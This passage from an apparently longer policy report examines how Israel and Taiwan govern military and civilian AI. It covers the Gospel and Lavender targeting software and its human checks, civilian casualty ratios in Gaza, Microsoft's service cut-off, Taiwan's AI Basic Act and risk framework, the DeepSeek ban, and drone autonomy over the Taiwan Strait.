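One possible explanation for such brief checks is automation bias, or undue deference to a machine. A person may assume that software is more neutral than a colleague, or stop looking closely after it has given many correct answers. Human Rights Watch cites studies in which people kept relying on automated results despite contrary information, though Shereshevsky's experiment suggested the opposite.

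Some of the testimony sounds like automation bias. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine's coldness made the work easier. He also said that officers at first checked whether Lavender was making mistakes, but relaxed after it proved right most of the time. If 10 per cent of the names are wrong, an officer who looks at 50 a day will see about 45 correct ones, and can easily come to feel that checking is a waste of time.

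But the sources also told Abraham that they had to treat Lavender's decision essentially as an order, and that superiors shouted at them to produce more targets. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds because those are his instructions may have no psychological bias. Training or a clearer screen might help an officer who trusts software too much, but neither would help one whose superiors have told him not to check. Auditing how often people overrule Ukrainian software, as The Cipher Brief proposes, would detect either problem but not show which one it was.

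### Did the software raise the death toll?

Ben Daniel's essay in +972 Magazine, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), argues that Israel's leaders intended to kill on a mass scale and that AI gave them the means. He calls the result genocide, a charge Israel rejects. To support his argument, he cites a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth about a cabinet discussion some 48 hours into the war. According to the report, the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, answered that the army did not have that many approved targets.

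Some hold commanders mainly responsible, emphasising that people chose how to use the software. JFJFP's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* takes this view, although it also calls the assault a high-tech killing campaign. +972 Magazine's figures for five campaigns in Gaza help test both explanations.

| Campaign | Days | Targets attacked | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
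| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021, first use of Gospel | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 7 October to 10 November 2023 | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The Israeli army attacked no more targets per day with Gospel in 2021 than it had without it in 2008–09 or 2012. The 2021 campaign killed about 260 Palestinians. Having the software was therefore not enough to produce the pace or the death toll of 2023. In the first five days of the 2023 war, the army attacked 537 targets a day, more than its daily average over the war's first 35 days. It had not yet approved the general use of Lavender's lists, so Lavender cannot explain that early pace.

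Software may matter more for how long an army can sustain its strikes. Intelligence sources said that at 100 to 200 targets a day, the air force ran out of targets with military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it kept up a much faster pace for longer. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the army's prepared list had run low and that officers used Gospel to generate hundreds of new targets. Halevi's answer implies that a shortage of approved targets had been a constraint, which supports part of Ben Daniel's argument.

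The number of deaths per target rose too. The UN counted 2,251 Palestinians killed in the 2014 war, or about 0.4 for each target that Israel attacked. By 11 November 2023 the count was 11,078, or about 0.7 per target. The death toll was almost five times as high, with roughly two and a half times as many targets and almost twice as many deaths per target. A faster supply of targets would not by itself make each attack deadlier. These ratios are rough, because ground fighting also killed people in both wars and the army may have counted targets differently.

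The number of families that lost ten or more members rose even more sharply, from 20 in 2014 to at least 312 by 11 November 2023. That fits the decision to attack suspected militants at home, along with other decisions that people made. The army raised the permitted number of civilian deaths and, in the words of the air force's chief of staff, stopped warning residents with a small first strike on the roof "where there is an enemy".

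One officer's example shows why these decisions mattered more than Lavender's errors. He imagined 100 strikes on houses that were each thought to hold one Hamas member and ten civilians. With a 10 per cent error rate, ten strikes would hit families with no militant among them and kill 110 civilians. The other 90 would kill the intended men and 900 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent only 110 of the 1,010 civilian deaths.

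B. also said that after the first week the limit fell from 15 civilians to five, while the software stayed the same. The lower limit made it "really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. The army later raised the limit again. This is only one man's recollection, but it is unusually direct evidence that the limit controlled how many strikes went ahead.

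Commanders' rules therefore explain more of the harm than the software does. Still, without Lavender the army would have found it hard to treat every junior member of Hamas as a target, because it did not know who most of them were. In earlier wars, building a case against each person took so long that the list was limited to a few dozen senior men. Without the software, commanders might have bombed fewer family homes, or they might have attacked more high-rises instead. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because Netanyahu reportedly replied to Halevi that he did not care about targets and wanted buildings brought down.

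All six of Abraham's sources said that the massacres of 7 October strongly influenced the army's rules on opening fire. By their account, the army abandoned existing safeguards within days or weeks, often to save time, which is consistent with the crowding-out claim. But several also spoke of revenge, and attacking a junior militant asleep at home was not urgent in the way that stopping an incoming missile is. The army created much of the time pressure itself by deciding to attack so many people so quickly.

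E. said that the army wanted to save its bombs because it worried about a war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. The shortage of guided bombs helps explain why officers used unguided ones on family homes. According to E., the wish to save bombs was also the main reason the army soon stopped bombing junior militants.

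## Israel's rules for military and civilian AI

The army defends its use of Gospel and Lavender by citing a procedure that the Intelligence Directorate's own staff must apply, so it matters who checks that they follow it. The IDF's rule is that such software can never be the sole basis for identifying a target, "regardless of how accurate" it is. This is stricter than what Israel accepts as law. In 2024 Israel told the UN that international law does not require "human control" over weapons. On that view, the army could drop its rule without breaking the law, provided its attacks still met the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

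### Military lawyers who advise and investigate

The Military Advocate General, the army's chief lawyer, heads a corps that advises commanders on the law and prosecutes soldiers who break it. Itay Offir took the post in November 2025. In a letter published by Verfassungsblog (2025), critics told him that the Military Justice Law obliges him to order an investigation whenever there is suspicion of war crimes. They added that investigations must be prompt, independent and effective, as the Turkel Commission, an Israeli inquiry, had required.

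The two jobs can conflict. If a military lawyer approves a strike that later looks unlawful, colleagues in the same corps decide whether to investigate. During the 2026 war on Iran, Offir spent 40 days in the underground command post with the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, according to The Jerusalem Post. The newspaper credits him with influencing directives to evacuate certain Iranian sites that Israel could lawfully attack but where the harm to others might be high. A lawyer involved in planning can change a plan before anyone dies, but may find it harder to judge that plan impartially afterwards.

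The corps has several hundred lawyers, and in June 2026 the army was examining more than 3,000 incidents. According to the Jerusalem Post, reports on the main ones may take another five years. Offir's predecessor resigned in October 2025 after admitting that she had illegally leaked video evidence in a case about the abuse of a detainee. The army has never published a final account of air strikes in Jabalya in October 2023 that killed dozens of civilians, perhaps more than 100. A proper account of such a strike would show whether software recommended the target and what the analyst checked.

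Even a completed investigation might not examine why the software suggested a particular person as a target. The Jerusalem Post expects Offir to set a high bar before concluding that a soldier killed civilians deliberately and not by mistake. An officer who accepted a wrong recommendation in good faith would probably be treated as having made a mistake, which could end the case.

### Whether software needs a weapons review

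Israel has no treaty obligation to review new weapons, and published accounts conflict on whether it does. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026) describes Israel's reviews as similar in function to those under Article 36, but it names no office that carries them out and no weapon that failed one.

A further problem is that Gospel and Lavender recommend targets and so may not count as weapons. The Lieber Institute's *The IDF Introduces Artificial Intelligence to the Battlefield* argues that the army's AI tools are new means of warfare and need a legal review. It compares them to a cyberattack that disables air defences so that aircraft can bomb a target, which would also need one. It bases this argument partly on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Israel has joined and whose UN committee links the right to life to reviews of new weapons. But it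 discusses what lawyers should examine "should Israel decide" to review the tools, which suggests that its author knew of no such review.

A review might not have prevented much of the harm in Gaza. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* concludes that both systems could in principle pass one, and that the problem is how the army uses them. In the officers' accounts, the danger came from the score threshold, the 20-second checks and the permitted number of civilian deaths, all of which commanders could change after a review. An approval would be useful only if it limited such choices and lapsed when commanders exceeded the limits.

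In a 2025 submission to the UN, Israel listed legal reviews among the steps states should take for "military AI capabilities", a phrase broad enough to include Gospel. It also called for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, but did not explain how its own army conducts such reviews or oversight.

### What the army disclosed about Gospel

On 10 December 2023, nine weeks into the war, the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) filed a freedom-of-information request about Gospel and asked the army's lawyers to examine the system urgently. The Jerusalem Post reported that ACRI was worried about decisions nobody could explain. An analyst who can't see why the software picked a building can't judge whether the building is a military objective, and can't justify the attack to anyone else.

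The army replied on 18 February 2024. According to ACRI's *Examining the use of "The Gospel" System*, the army said that Gospel presents the information behind each suggestion in a form the analyst can easily collect and understand. The rest of the reply described the same two steps, an analyst's independent check and a separate approval, that the army later set out in its public paper.

If that is accurate, it partly answers the black-box objection, because analysts can check sources more easily than an unexplained score. But they may still not know how the software weighed those sources or what it left out. ACRI's summary of the reply, like the later paper, gives no figures for rejected suggestions or checking times.

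Eleven days later the Military Advocate General's corps, which advises the army on its attacks, told ACRI that the use of Gospel was "fully consistent" with Israeli and international law. In April, after +972 Magazine described Lavender, ACRI and the Akevot Institute, an Israeli research group, asked the attorney general for an independent outside team to examine the army's use of Gospel. There is no public sign that the government appointed one.

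The Jerusalem Post had expected ACRI to petition the High Court of Justice next, but no petition or ruling on Gospel is publicly known. The court can order the army to explain itself, though much of the evidence would be secret. Parliament's foreign affairs and defence committee also supervises the army, mostly in private. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, is another possible check. By March 2025 the comptroller's office had begun audits of the army on 29 subjects, according to a government court filing. Auditors with security clearance could examine a sample of Gospel's suggestions without making the intelligence public.

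### New bodies for military AI

On 1 January 2025 the defence ministry announced an AI and Autonomy Administration, its first new administration in more than two decades. Lappin reports in *Israel's new AI initiative is set to enhance its military edge* that the administration leads research, development and acquisition for all branches of the army. Zamir, then the ministry's director general, said it would improve operational superiority and help soldiers work with autonomous systems. The announced mandate does not give it a legal role or the job of testing systems independently.

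The army has since created its own Information and Artificial Intelligence Division, within the directorate responsible for communications, computing and cyber defence. It brings together projects from several units, including Mamram, the army's computing centre. Egozi's *New AI Division In IDF* describes a new unit in the division made up largely of reservists from the technology industry. Commanders had noticed that such reservists could solve in days problems that had held up regular units for months. The army hopes the unit will get new tools into combat sooner, which would leave less time for testing unless testing also speeds up.

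Egozi adds that the division is "expected to strengthen governance, testing and standardization", but doesn't say who expects this or describe any test. A central division could set common standards and keep a record of failures, but it would be checking tools it also develops, as Ukraine's Defence AI Center might. The Israeli division may also have no authority over Gospel and Lavender, because intelligence analysts use them under a different directorate's procedure.

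The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank at Tel Aviv University, wants Israel's armed forces to use AI more widely. Hadas Lorber argued for this in INSS's *The Pentagon's AI-First Doctrine and Its Implications for Modern Warfare*, published less than three weeks into the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran. She cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse intelligence, identify targets and simulate possible operations. She argues that Israel should stop treating AI as a set of separate tools and build it into command, intelligence and the planning of operations on several fronts.

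She also wants Israel to help shape governance frameworks and international standards, partly to preserve its legitimacy, but she names no institution, test or rule for doing this. She is much more specific about adopting AI, asking for data infrastructure, computing power and closer ties with the technology industry. The American doctrine she takes as a model includes removing bureaucratic barriers, some of which may be safety checks. Her evidence from Iran concerns how quickly the military could process information, and doesn't show whether the resulting targets were correct.

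### Civilian policy before and after the attack

In December 2023, ten weeks after the Hamas attack, Israel's science ministry published a national policy on AI regulation and ethics. The ministry asked each regulator to deal with AI in its own field rather than proposing a general AI law. A banking regulator would handle lending software, for instance, and the health ministry diagnostic tools. Regulators would follow common principles and rely where possible on voluntary standards and guidance (soft law). The policy treats risk as harm to people, and its concerns include discrimination, poor human oversight, unexplained decisions, and threats to safety and privacy.

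This approach has gaps, because some uses, such as software that screens job applicants, have no obvious regulator. The ministry published a draft with the same approach in late 2022, about a year before the attack, so the attack cannot explain the gaps or Israel's choice of soft law.

*Strengthening the Global Leadership of Israeli High-Tech in the Age of AI* (2026) uses "risk" differently, and the "strategic risk" in its summary is that Israel's technology industry will lose its leading position. The industry produces about 17 per cent of GDP and more than half of exports. The Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency that funds technology companies, published this draft strategy for industry comment in April. The strategy's five-year targets include more than ten AI companies worth over a billion dollars each and ten new chip-design start-ups, but none of the targets concerns accidents,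 audits or harm to users.

The authority's draft proposes some safety measures, including regulatory sandboxes for particular sectors, a way to certify the safety of autonomous systems, and a larger Israeli role in setting international standards. It presents these mainly as ways to help companies develop and sell their products. A safety certificate for a delivery robot could still protect pedestrians if the certifying body is free to refuse it.

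The authority lists the war among the difficulties the industry has survived, with the pandemic and political instability. Its reasons for urgency are competition from the United States and China and the threat that AI agents pose to Israeli software companies, both of which Israel would face in peacetime too. The draft gives safety a small place, but this is weak evidence that the war has crowded safety out.

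Civilian and military policy overlap. The authority wants Israeli AI applications to lead in defence as well as in fields such as finance and digital health. Companies it supports may therefore sell to the army, but the army's use of their products depends on the military's own checks.

### Microsoft and the intelligence unit

Microsoft, a foreign supplier, has imposed the most visible restriction so far. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said that its standard terms prohibit such use.

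On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. He did not name the unit, but the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, summarising the Guardian's reporting, identifies it as Unit 8200, whose head of AI gave the 2023 lecture on ranking suspected militants.

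Lavender depends on surveillance data, so restricting where the army can store such data might also affect targeting. But Microsoft acted over surveillance and made no finding about strikes. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* explains that customers must also keep AI under human oversight. The company would struggle to enforce that condition in an operations room, since it does not open customers' files in this kind of investigation. Its investigators worked from financial records, internal documents and messages and, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* notes, never examined the contents of the military data. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access.

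The unit also appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's report, weeks before Microsoft cut off the services. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, and Amazon did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. One company's refusal may therefore cause only a short interruption if a competitor is willing to serve the same customer.

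The effects within Microsoft may last longer. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported in May 2026 that the head of Microsoft's Israeli branch was leaving after the investigation, and that the company had put the branch under its French management. Microsoft has also introduced human rights checks that could stop a similar contract before it begins, though the company continues its cybersecurity work for Israel.

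### Loitering munitions for export

Israel is also a supplier. Among its best-known exports are loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they or their operators find a target, then dive into it and explode. The Lieber Institute's study of Israeli industry compares several:

| Weapon and maker | What the machine does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| L-Spike (Rafael) | Recognises possible targets while circling | Identifies the target and authorises the dive; can supervise up to four missiles |
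| Harop (Israel Aerospace Industries) | Searches a set area by itself | Supervises remotely and can abort the attack |
| SkyStriker (Elbit) | Navigates and tracks | Chooses the target and can abort the attack |

A Lieber Institute study describes the Mini-Harpy, a relative of the Harop, as having selectable modes, so a buyer can choose how much a person decides. One mode gives the weapon greater autonomy against targets that emit signals, such as radars. The study's conclusion that the decision to use lethal force in such weapons "remains entirely a human one" is therefore too general.

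The main safeguards are the video feed, the operator's judgment and the ability to abort. The study found no public evidence of fixed limits in the software, such as a minimum confidence that an object is military before the weapon attacks it. It attributes this partly to continuous combat, which has led Israeli companies to improve weapons as they are used rather than build in legal constraints from the start. This suggests that a threat can affect safety even if no government suspends a rule.

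Safeguards that depend on the operator are harder to preserve when a weapon is exported. Rafael has sold the missile family that includes the L-Spike to 41 countries, whose soldiers have different training and supervision. Israeli companies need licences from the defence ministry to export weapons. A licence can restrict who receives a Mini-Harpy, but Israeli officials will not be present when its operator chooses the mode. The state also owns Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries and buys from both, so it has a financial interest in the sales it regulates. Software is especially hard to control because a company can send an update across a border without shipping anything.

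## Taiwan's AI Basic Act and its treatment of defence

Taiwan, unlike Ukraine and Israel, has a general law on AI. Its parliament, the Legislative Yuan, adopted the Artificial Intelligence Basic Act on 23 December 2025, and the Act took effect on 14 January 2026. Ukraine relies on voluntary rules while it drafts a statute, and Israel leaves AI to the regulators of each field. The difference is limited, because a "basic act" in Taiwan mainly sets tasks for the government. The law scholar 章忠信 (2026) classes this one as soft law addressed to public agencies.

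Legislators introduced a first bill in 2019, but the government announced its own draft only in July 2024. *The Enactment of Taiwan AI Basic Act* (Yu, Hsieh and Liu, 2026) attributes much of the delay to a decision to wait to see how other countries regulated AI. In May 2025, DIGITIMES reported in *Taiwan weighs AI basic law in face of national security concerns* that the government had reservations about the draft, partly on security grounds. Parliament passed the law in December 2025.

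### Principles now, duties later

Article 4 lists seven principles for the government to follow. AI should benefit society without damaging the environment, respect human autonomy, protect personal data, withstand attacks, come with enough disclosure for people to judge its risks, avoid discrimination, and leave someone accountable for the results. Human autonomy is the most relevant to the debate about weapons. The English translation requires the government to "ensure human oversight". The official Chinese text uses a weaker verb, 允許 ("allow"), and a system can allow oversight even when nobody has time to exercise it.

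The National Science and Technology Council, which promotes and funds research, is the central authority for the Act. Ministries and regulators handle AI in their own fields, and a committee chaired by the premier coordinates them. The Ministry of Digital Affairs classifies risks and provides testing tools. According to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025), opposition parties used their majority to name the council as the central authority. The ruling party objected that basic laws traditionally do not name one.

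The Act leaves important questions to later rules, including which uses count as high-risk, who is liable when a high-risk system causes harm, and how victims get compensation. Article 18 gives the government two years, until January 2028, to bring its laws into line with the Act. Under Article 19, public bodies must assess the risks of the AI they use and adopt internal controls. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists deadlines of six months for assessing existing uses and twelve months for adopting the controls.

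### The dispute over a law without penalties

Taiwanese rights groups wanted much more. The Judicial Reform Foundation's *Is Anyone There?* argues that a basic law should at least give people enforceable rights, such as an explanation of an automated decision or the chance to opt out of one, and should also ban some uses of AI outright. The foundation found neither in the draft, and the final Act also lacks both. Article 16 requires regulators to restrict or prohibit AI that causes certain harms, but only "in accordance with the law", so a ban still needs a basis in another statute.

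The Taiwan Association for Human Rights' *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air* criticised the 2024 draft for leaving the relationship between the lead authority and other agencies unclear. It also warned that a clause favouring new technology could override laws on personal data and medical devices. Article 11 of the final Act still favours new technology where laws conflict, provided the result is consistent with the seven principles. Privacy is one of these principles, so the condition offers some protection, but the principle is so general that a court would have wide discretion to side with the developer.

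The split in authority could cause trouble. A hospital's diagnostic software might concern the health ministry, the digital ministry, the science council and a city government, and the health ministry has to write the binding rule. Yu and colleagues, writing for Taiwan's representative office in Singapore, argue that this arrangement has an advantage, because detailed rules for fast-moving technology soon become outdated, while regulators can keep turning stable principles into tests, purchasing conditions and guidance for each field. The digital ministry says in its human rights impact assessment that existing law on personal data and employment still applies when an organisation uses AI.

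This argument is reasonable where a strong law already exists, since an employer that discriminates through software is still discriminating. It is less convincing for uses that no current law covers, because people harmed before 2028 may have only the principles to rely on.

### How the digital ministry sorts risks

The government has met some of its early deadlines. In March 2026 it published impact assessments on children, human rights and gender. However, it calls the human rights assessment a provisional stocktaking and leaves concrete measures to each authority. The digital ministry also drafted guidelines for labelling AI-generated content. The premier's committee first met on 23 June, according to IFLR's *From principles to practice* (2026).

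The most important document so far is the digital ministry's AI Risk Classification Framework, which came out on 7 July, after the ministry had aimed for the first quarter of the year. It gives regulators a procedure in four steps. If the health ministry applied it to software that decides which emergency patients a doctor sees first, officials would:

1. Record how hospitals use the software, what technology it relies on and whom it affects.
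2. Compare it with a table of 20 risk types, such as discrimination, security flaws and excessive trust in the machine.
3. Judge whether it could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. If so, it is high-risk.
4. Check whether existing rules deal with the danger, and fill any gaps with measures ranging from industry guidance to prior approval or a ban.

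In the third step, officials must ignore existing safeguards, so they can't classify the software as harmless just because a nurse is supposed to check its ranking. This rule is sound, because a nominal human check may achieve little. The ministry also asks regulators to consider what society loses by not using AI, which may make some decisions more lenient.

High-risk products must carry warnings, and the government must settle who is liable for them. But the risk classification framework does not directly bind private organisations (Tseng and Cheng, 2026, *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*). They will have to wait for their own regulator's rules.

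### What the Act says about defence

The Act does not exempt the military, and none of its 20 articles mentions defence or the armed forces. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has an explicit military exclusion.

Article 5 of the Act requires the government to ensure that AI does not cause "disruption of social order, national security, or the ecological environment". Regulators could cite this clause to restrict an application that threatens Taiwan, such as a chatbot that sends officials' questions to Beijing. The clause does not exempt the army from safety measures on the grounds that China might invade.

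Read literally, Article 19 also covers the defence ministry, because it applies whenever "the government" uses AI to perform its duties. That would include the drones and command software that Taiwan is acquiring to resist an invasion. Article 18 would also oblige the ministry to review its own regulations by January 2028. But the ministry would be assessing itself, and the Act does not require it to publish the result or set a penalty for failing to produce one.

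The framework of July 2026 then narrowed the Act's reach. Paragraph 2.2 limits it mainly to civilian applications and "explicitly excludes military uses" (明確排除軍事用途). Defence laws and regulations are to govern the research, deployment and use of military AI, but the paragraph doesn't identify any. A ministry's framework cannot repeal an article of a statute, so the duty to assess risks arguably survives, but the armed forces lack an official method for assessing those risks, or at least a public one.

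It is odd that officials excluded military systems from the procedure for managing AI risks, because they evidently understood the risks that matter most in a targeting system. The ministry's appendix of serious harms includes a major defence decision-making system whose algorithm nobody can audit, and a strategic failure caused by blindly following AI advice. One of the 20 risk types is the danger that companies or states competing for an advantage in AI will deploy systems before testing them fully.

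In June 2023 the Taiwanese lawyer 陳建佑 asked in the title of an article whether AI laws were leaving out autonomous weapons. Taiwan's AI law so far has no specific rule on them. International humanitarian law still applies to any strike, but it does not include a procedure for testing software.

The Act's exclusion of defence is poor evidence of crowding out. The EU also excludes military AI, and most of its members do not expect an invasion. The digital ministry gives no reason for the exclusion, and it may have had no authority over the armed forces. It would be stronger evidence if the government had weakened an existing defence rule to field AI sooner.

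### The ban on DeepSeek

Taiwan has restricted some civilian AI because of the threat from China. On 31 January 2025 the digital ministry said that government agencies should not use DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had just become popular worldwide. Three days later Premier Cho Jung-tai announced a ban across all government agencies (Taipei Times, 2025). The ban came eleven months before the Basic Act, and its legal basis was the cabinet's 2019 principles on products that endanger national cybersecurity.

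The ban extends to public schools, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Public universities and research institutes can get permission to use the model, and the science council's minister advised them to download it to computers that hold no personal data. The risk framework does not cover the armed forces, but the OECD's *US and Taiwan tighten controls on Chinese AI investments and applications* (2025) reports that the defence ministry reaffirmed its own ban on DeepSeek and WeChat on military devices.

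The main danger is that an official might paste a confidential document into DeepSeek, which would send it to a server in China, where companies must by law give data to the authorities on demand. Taiwan already forbade officials to enter confidential information into any generative AI, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*. The ban adds protection in case someone ignores that rule. It does not cover officials' private phones or ordinary citizens' use of DeepSeek.

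It also combines two problems, data leaks and political bias, that need different remedies. A copy of the model running on a disconnected computer cannot send data to China, but it may still repeat Beijing's account of Taiwan's history. Banning the app addresses the leaks. A downloaded copy inside another company's product would still raise the problem of bias, and the buyer might not know it was there.

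An opposition legislator, Lee Yen-hsiu, complained that the ministry had not explained the ban properly and that its breadth could hinder research and teaching. The exception for universities partly addresses this, though the ban still covers public schools. Such measures can also have motives other than the threat of invasion. In the same week, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to block its model in Italy out of concern for personal data. Taiwan's situation better explains why its ban reaches so far into public life and why its officials also worry about propaganda.

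### Testing for leaks and manipulation

In November 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, published tests of five Chinese AI apps. Taipei Times reported that the bureau first checked each app against 15 security indicators, such as whether it requested the user's location or collected screenshots. Tongyi violated 11 of them, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, and Yiyan nine. DeepSeek, the only one of the five that the government had specifically banned, violated the fewest, with eight.

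The bureau then tested the models' answers using ten indicators from the AI Evaluation Center, which the digital ministry set up with two research institutes. Some answers described Taiwan as a province of China or as governed from Beijing. The models also avoided terms such as "democracy" and would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Such answers could mislead a student, or a civil servant who asks for a neutral summary of a territorial dispute.

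The bureau also reported that the models could easily produce defamatory or inflammatory text and could help someone run malicious code on another computer, but many language models can do both to some degree. The results support the claim that these models favour Beijing's positions. They can't show whether an American app would have collected less data, because the bureau tested only Chinese products.

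Three days after the results came out, the deputy digital minister, Isabel Hou, told legislators that all government agencies were prohibited from using Chinese AI applications. The Taipei Times also quoted her as calling a wider ban "an option to be considered". The newspaper had earlier reported that no public-sector ban covered the other four apps. The government may have extended the ban in between, or Hou may have been referring to the general principles of 2019.

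Besides Chinese apps, the evaluation centre has assessed 163 language models, according to Taiwan News. It judged them on their grasp of traditional Chinese, their understanding of Taiwanese society and their alignment with Taiwan's values. The last criterion needs care because Taiwan's parties disagree sharply about China, and a model could score well by repeating the government's position without being accurate. Audrey Tang, the digital minister when the centre opened, described a programme that also covers privacy, fairness and resistance to attack.

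These tests help people choose a model, but they offer much less protection against someone who uses AI to manipulate Taiwanese voters, since a propagandist in China can use any model and has no reason to submit it for testing. The digital ministry's framework lists this danger separately, under "cognitive warfare".

### A language model of Taiwan's own

Taiwan also wants an alternative to foreign models. The science council funds TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, a language model adapted to the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan. Far more Chinese text online comes from the mainland than from Taiwan, so a model trained on whatever is available tends to pick up mainland vocabulary and political assumptions. Building a model in Taiwan does not by itself solve this problem. In October 2023 a Taiwanese research institute had to withdraw one of its models after it produced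 controversial answers.

The Control Yuan, the state body that investigates government failings, looked into the episode and found that TAIDE lacked training data. The TAIDE team had collected data without systematic help from the government and had obtained only 58 datasets from public bodies, of which only two were available in full on the state's open-data platform. The investigators blamed the digital ministry for neglecting the problem and the cabinet for failing to coordinate a response.

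In December 2025 the ministry released a trial version of a national collection of AI training data, with material from more than 200 agencies, according to *The Department of Data Science and Technology has launched the Beta version* (Yang, 2025). It also published a standard licence setting out how developers may use such data.

Lin Yi-jing, the current digital minister, says "sovereign AI" requires computing infrastructure under Taiwanese law as well as a model that reflects the country's perspective. Local computers would keep sensitive questions within Taiwan, and could keep a model working if an attack cut the island's undersea cables, provided the data centre still had electricity. But TAIDE's developers started from a foreign pretrained model, so they depend on another country's company for new versions and inherit flaws they may not be able to find. A Taiwanese model can also produce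 false information or leak personal data, and officials would need to test it as strictly as a Chinese one.

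## Taiwan's drones and command systems for resisting an invasion

The digital ministry's risk framework leaves military AI to Taiwan's armed forces, whose main task is to stop a Chinese landing. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and a transport ship at 15 knots (28 kilometres an hour) could cross it in under five hours. Satellites would probably show ships and troops gathering well before that. But Taiwan might not know whether it was facing an exercise or an invasion until the ships sailed, and the troops would be much harder to defeat once they had landed and unloaded their vehicles.

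China would also try to cut the defenders' communications in those hours by jamming radio and satellite signals and striking radar stations and headquarters. Taiwan therefore wants many cheap weapons that small units along the coast can launch without waiting for orders. The government says drones would turn any conflict zone into a "hellscape" for the Chinese military, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan president pushes $8b military drone bill ahead of crucial vote* (2026).

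### Why a drone over the strait may have to work alone

An operator on the beach can lose contact with a drone even without jamming, because radio signals travel in nearly straight lines while the earth curves. The maximum range is roughly 4.12 × (√*a* + √*b*) kilometres, where *a* and *b* are the heights of the operator's antenna and the drone above the sea in metres. With a 10-metre mast and a drone at 100 metres, the range is 54 kilometres. If the drone drops to 20 metres to hide from a ship's radar, the range falls to 31 kilometres. An antenna on a mountain or a second drone relaying the signal would extend the range, but China would try to jam or destroy them.

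The target also moves while the drone is in flight. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour towards a ship that a radar last detected 75 kilometres away would arrive half an hour later, when the ship may be 14 kilometres from that position. If the ship could have turned in any direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 600 square kilometres. Taiwan would know roughly where an invasion fleet was heading, which narrows the search, but a drone without a link to its pilot would still have to find the ship and recognise it. In Ukraine a pilot usually sees the target on video before terminal guidance takes over, but far out in the strait the pilot may never see it, in which case the drone would be an autonomous weapon.

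The economy ministry is funding some of the necessary technology through a six-year industrial programme that includes onboard AI chips and vision guidance, according to 陳 (2026) in *台灣立法院總預算審查通過634億元的無人載具發展方案* ("Taiwan's legislature passes a NT$63.4 billion plan for unmanned vehicles"). When China blocks satellite navigation, drones are supposed to compare the terrain with stored data and seek targets autonomously. This description conflates navigation with target recognition. Terrain comparison helps a drone navigate, but it works poorly over open water, which has no landmarks. Finding a ship requires recognition software, and 陳 does not say whether a person would have to confirm what the software found.

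Planners want large numbers of drones because most would fail. If one drone in ten hit its target, and disabling a landing ship took five hits, Taiwan would need 50 drones per ship and 10,000 for a fleet of 200. The hit rate and the number of hits needed are guesses, and small warheads may only damage a large ship's radar or bridge. But on these assumptions, a plan for tens of thousands of drones is not excessive. Autonomy is attractive because 10,000 drones would be very hard to launch within a few hours if each needed a pilot and a clear radio channel.

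### Targets at sea and targets in towns

Distinguishing military targets from civilians is easier at sea than in a town. A warship is large, has a characteristic shape and has no civilians living around it. After hours of open fighting, most foreign merchant ships would have left the strait or stayed out of it. A drone that attacks only large amphibious ships in a marked area, for a limited time, is therefore much easier to justify than the drones near Chasiv Yar, which reportedly attacked everything they saw.

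China's army has practised landings with civilian car ferries. The *San Remo Manual*, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by international experts, treats an enemy merchant ship carrying troops as a lawful target, but the same ferry is protected if it is carrying only civilians to safety. The two may look identical on camera. Merchant ships' identity signals would help only if their crews left the transmitters on and told the truth.

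The law also protects hospital ships, small coastal fishing boats and people in the water after a sinking. Fishing boats are a hard case because China's maritime militia uses vessels that resemble ordinary ones. Software trained to find small landing craft might mistake a fishing boat or a lifeboat for one, and if the drone has no link to an operator, nobody can check the target. Limiting unlinked drones to large ships would avoid many of these mistakes, but a person would then have to select the smaller craft that carry soldiers to the beach.

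Proportionality judgments change most at the shoreline, because many of Taiwan's likely landing beaches are close to towns. A drone that misses the fleet and keeps searching could end up over houses. A safe design would make it crash into the sea when its time runs out or when it crosses a set line on the map. Once Chinese troops were fighting in the streets, there would be little case for letting such a drone choose targets.

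### What Taiwan has ordered

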